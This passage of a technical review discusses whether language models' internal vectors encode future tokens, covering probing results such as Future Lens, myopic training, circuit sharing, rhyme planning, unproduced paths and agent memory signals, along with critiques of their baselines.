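$$I(h;F \mid S) = 0.$$

Suppose half of all texts that begin "The lawyer questioned the" continue with "judge" and the other half with "witness". No probe on the vector at the second "the" can correctly predict the next word more than half the time, however powerful the probe or the model.

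The limit on prediction accuracy is different when the model, rather than a person, writes the continuation. If the model always chooses its most probable token, $S$ and the model's parameters determine every later token, so perfect prediction is possible in principle. The conditional information is still zero, because someone with $S$ could run the model and get the same tokens. If the model draws each token at random from its probabilities, the vector can contain the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

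Every successful prediction is an inference from $S$, and either the model or the probe may have made it. At one extreme, the vector records only the words so far, and the probe has learned which words tend to follow them. At the other, the model has already computed a later word, and the vector encodes it in a form that a simple probe can read. The probe could be equally accurate in both cases. Own-token and text-only baselines help to distinguish them by measuring how accurately a probe predicts later words when it has to make the whole inference itself.

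### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how much a single vector reveals about later tokens in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. In their example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". Predicting "New" from the vector at "in" is the model's normal task, so they focused on "York" and the tokens after it. They compared four methods:

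- A linear map turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
- A linear map turns the vector into an estimate of the last-layer vector at a later position, and the model's own output step converts this into a token.
- As in Patchscopes, the researchers insert the vector into a second run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about".
- They replace the unrelated prompt with ten input vectors, trained to make the second run continue like the original.

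The test covered 1,000 positions in ordinary text. The table gives the accuracy for the second token after the probed one, using vectors from layer 14, where the learned prompt did best. The averages for the four methods combine separate results for short and long tokens.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Counts of word pairs in 900,000 documents | 20% |
| Fixed unrelated prompt | 20% |
| Linear map to a later vector | 25% |
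| Linear map to the vocabulary | 25% |
| Learned prompt | 49% |

The linear maps beat the word-pair baseline by only about five percentage points. The learned prompt did far better, but it had two advantages, one of which is that the second run can add new inferences, as a verbalizer can.

The second run's other advantage is that, according to the paper's formulas, it receives the tokens in between. To predict "York", it gets the inserted vector followed by the word "New", which the linear maps don't get. For the fourth token, it gets three correct tokens. This may be why accuracy on names of several tokens falls so slowly with distance, from 44% for the second token to 42% for the third and 37% for the fourth. A fairer baseline would use the same learned prompt and the same tokens in between, but insert a vector from an unrelated text.

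Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and later tokens are probably easier to predict at those positions too. The learned prompt predicted the second token correctly 95% of the time when GPT-J was more than 90% confident of the next token, but only 26% of the time when its confidence was below 30%. A vector seems to carry the most information about later tokens when the text so far makes them easy to predict.

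Accuracy for the next token was highest in the last layer, but accuracy for the token after it peaked in the middle layers, which suggests that the model handles later tokens differently from the next one. The last layers may make information about later tokens less accessible as they specialize in predicting the next token.

### Preparation or by-product

Developers train a model to predict only the next token at each position, so it is not obvious why a vector should help predict later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. According to the "pre-caching" hypothesis, the model computes some things at a position because later positions will use them, even though they don't help predict the next token. According to the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens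 to help at later positions.

Training can produce pre-caching because later positions attend to earlier ones. Write $\theta_i$ for the model's parameters as used at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$. The gradient that training follows is a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while those with $j>i$ change the computation at position $i$ to help a later prediction. Wu and colleagues remove the $j>i$ terms in what they call myopic training. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but training no longer adjusts the earlier computation to help later predictions. The difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model measures how much preparing for later predictions helps.

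They first used a synthetic task in which preparation is valuable. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a signal that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. If the signal is 0, the correct output is $x_n$. If it is 1, the correct output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}).$$

Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a single layer. The task is much easier if each position has already calculated $\sin(10x_n)$ for its own number in the first layer, even though no position needs this value for its own output.

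With $p=0.01$, the scaled loss was 0.096 for the ordinary model, 1.10 for the myopic model, and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. The ordinary model learned to compute sines in advance even though, at this value of $p$, the chance that a given sine will not be used at any of the next ten positions is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

A linear probe recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the vector after the first layer but not from the input. Because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation, the model must have calculated the sine, not the probe. This result is much clearer evidence of calculation by the model than a successful prediction of "York".

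The results for language were different. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million texts of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of this reduction, or 94%. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a text, where there are few earlier tokens to use, and worse later on. The researchers also trained a model that took its earlier vectors from a finished ordinary model, so it could be trained solely to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model apparently loses little next-token accuracy by helping later positions.

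These results favour the by-product explanation for small language models, but in the Pythia family the advantage of ordinary over myopic training grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers started the Pythia experiments from models that had already received ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some of the preparation learned then. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for preparation. The test may therefore underestimate preparation in larger models, especially in long texts.

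### A third explanation

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add an explanation they call "circuit sharing". A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if something is useful to compute at some positions, training may teach the model to compute it everywhere, including where it has no use.

They tested this on a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Linear probes could recover the state of squares that had no effect on the next legal moves, though less accurately than squares that did. The researchers repeated the training and traced which parts of the gradient built the directions the probes read. For the irrelevant squares, the 95% confidence interval for the influence of the next-move signal ran from −4.7 to 2.7, so it may have been zero. The interval was 0.6 to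 3.1 for preparation and 2.9 to 9.9 for sharing. A probe can therefore find information that has no immediate use and is there mostly because it was useful at other positions.

Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a difference six times as large as in the GPT-2 experiment. They conclude that models need preparation to write coherent text but can learn simple grammar without it, since probes for grammatical features did about equally well on both kinds of model.

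Rofin and colleagues may have found a larger difference partly because of how they blocked preparation. In Wu and colleagues' version, later predictions can still train the matrices that produce keys and values from earlier vectors. Rofin and colleagues describe a block placed after the keys and values, which would also stop later predictions from training these matrices on earlier positions. The model could then do worse because it had not learned to extract the right information from earlier vectors, even if those vectors needed no special preparation.

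Their results for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, support the by-product explanation. They used an automatic method called a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's vectors into directions called features. They then removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Linear probes for tokens up to five places further ahead relied more on features that mainly affect the next prediction than on features that mainly affect later predictions. If preparation explained why probes can predict later tokens, the probes should have relied more on the second group.

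That result describes average text, but preparation may still matter for some kinds of content. Features with unusually high or low ratios of later to immediate effects were more often related to code or the formal structure of a text. Strengthening the features with high ratios made the model write more code and punctuation.

### Rhymes

Planning a word well before writing it can help a model write rhyming verse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies possible rhyming words before it begins a line, and that these candidates then shape the whole line.

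*Inside Anthropic's Haiku*, a blog summary, describes an example in which Claude follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ends in "a starving rabbit". The concepts "rabbit" and "habit" both became active early. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* points out that the word "carrot" probably also favoured "rabbit". This association could activate "rabbit" in prose too, without any plan for a rhyme. "Habit" has no such connection with carrots, so its early activation is better evidence that the model was looking for a rhyme.

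The zero-information argument matters here because the first line determines the sound of the rhyme. A probe at the end of that line can predict the sound of the next line's last word from "grab it" alone, which requires only that the vector carry information about the sound of words already written. A more informative test is whether the vector makes one particular rhyming word more likely, and whether changing that word also changes the words leading up to it.

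*What's the plan?* tests the second question by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's own. Steering at the end of the preceding line could change the rhyme, for example to "-ight", and also affected the words leading up to it. Steering had similar effects for answers to questions, such as "whale". If a model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, we would not expect the earlier words to change. The researchers found these effects across many models and conclude that implicit planning is universal. However, every later position can attend to the steered one, so the added vector might also influence the words in between directly.

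In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used linear probes to decode the future rhyme at the boundary between lines in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The rhyme could be decoded more clearly in larger models. But when they patched vectors at that boundary, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

Both studies may be right, because a model can respond to an added vector without normally depending on the information at that position. Later positions can attend directly to "grab it" in the first line, so the model may not need a copy of the rhyme at the line boundary. Ma and Rui's probes would then be detecting information that is present but not needed for the rhyme.

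Planning a rhyme also doesn't have to be preparation in Wu and colleagues' sense. Poets choose the words of a line to lead up to its ending, so a good guess about the last word helps predict the words before it. Next-token training can therefore reward a model for representing "rabbit" early, even without a signal from later positions.

### Paths the model doesn't take

A vector might also contain information about continuations the model doesn't produce. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested this on path-finding problems with more than one correct route. It estimated how much information the model's internal vectors shared with a correct route the model didn't produce, and how much they shared with an unrelated decoy. In short problems, the vectors of a model with ordinary next-token training shared 7.6 times as much information with the unproduced route as with the decoy.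 In long problems, where the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 60%, the ratio was only 1.45.

But the prompt may contain enough information to work out the rejected path, so a probe could be reconstructing it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to rule this out with Gemma-4-31B. Each prompt gives rules that connect labelled states into two paths with different rewards, and the model chooses one by answering "A" or "B". Sion trained a probe on the last vector before the answer to identify which of six candidates was the second state on the rejected path.

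The first version failed. The probe had to be right for both prompts in a pair, and it was for 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% for independent guesses. A baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. Further tests showed that the probe was too weak to identify even some labels stated explicitly in the prompt. It represented each candidate label by a static embedding, which doesn't encode where the label appears in the prompt.

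When Sion instead used contextual vectors from the places where the labels occur, the score rose to about 69%. This isn't clear evidence that the model represents the path it rejects, because the score could come from information about the chosen path combined with elimination. Only two states were at the right distance from the start, one on each path, and a control that identified the state on the chosen path and then named the other one scored 82%.

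### Swapping the roles

Sion then built pairs of prompts, or "worlds", that rule out this shortcut. The rejected path now splits into two branches. In one world, state X leads to a reward and state Y to a dead end, and in the other world they are swapped. The labels, the chosen path and the model's answer stay the same, so the probe's prediction must change between the worlds to be right in both.

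In the main version, the rules that differ come after the labels whose vectors the probe uses. Because of the causal mask, the label vectors are identical in both worlds, so a decoder that receives only these vectors and the model's choice cannot exceed 50% accuracy, as with other matched pairs. To do better, the probe must use a difference in the vector before the answer.

| What the probe had to identify | Correct |
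|---|---|
| First state on the chosen path, out of 12 candidates | 88.6% |
| Continuation of the chosen path | 75.6% |
| Continuation of the rejected path, changed rules after the labels | 52.1% |
| Continuation of the rejected path, changed rules before the labels | 70.3% |

The 52.1% does not differ significantly from guessing. The probe did well on the chosen path, so it was strong enough to find some structure. When the changed rules came before the labels, the label vectors could encode the difference. A decoder that used only the label vectors scored 44.5%, so the 70.3% seems to depend on combining them with the vector before the answer.

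The injectivity theorem implies that the last vector still determines each state's role, so the negative result shows only that this probe couldn't read the roles from it. A positive result wouldn't have shown that the model followed the rejected path step by step, because the model could have worked backwards from the reward. Sion treats these later results as exploratory, and they come from one model on one type of problem.

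Sion also found a statistical problem with paired tests. If a pair counts as solved only when both answers are right, independent guesses between two options solve 25% of pairs. But a probe that always gives opposite answers for the two worlds, in random order, solves half the pairs without any information about the roles. In a simulation, testing such a probe against 25% produced a false positive every time. The final test therefore compared accuracy in single worlds with 50%, and its significance calculation allowed for related worlds.

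### What an agent will need

Agents are language models that carry out long tasks in many steps. As the history of a task grows, an agent may need to compress it or recover something it removed earlier. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's vectors reveal these needs before the agent acts.

The researchers collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 task histories, and a language model labelled the points where compression or recall was necessary. They trained linear probes on the last vector before the next action and kept all histories of the same question together when dividing the data. The scores measure ranking, as in the chain-of-thought study, so guessing would score 0.5.

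| Input | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the history and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| All metadata tested | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Last vector before the action | 0.831 | 0.765 |

The length of the history explains much of the success for compression but very little for recall. Wang and colleagues also used controls based on the surface text, but they conclude from the table only that the vectors contain predictive information beyond the metadata. Metadata such as the number of turns leaves out nearly everything the agent has read and written. A classifier that reads the text is a much stricter comparison, especially because the labels describe what the situation required, not what the agent did next.

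In another comparison, the model received only the task instructions and the two most recent rounds of interaction, about 26% of the full text. The score for predicting recall fell only from 0.780 to 0.761, while the score for predicting compression fell from 0.829 to 0.776. The recent text is therefore enough to predict recall nearly as well as the full text does. If an agent has just written that it can't find a file it read earlier, for example, the probe would be detecting a need for recall that the agent has already expressed, even though it hasn't yet recalled the file.
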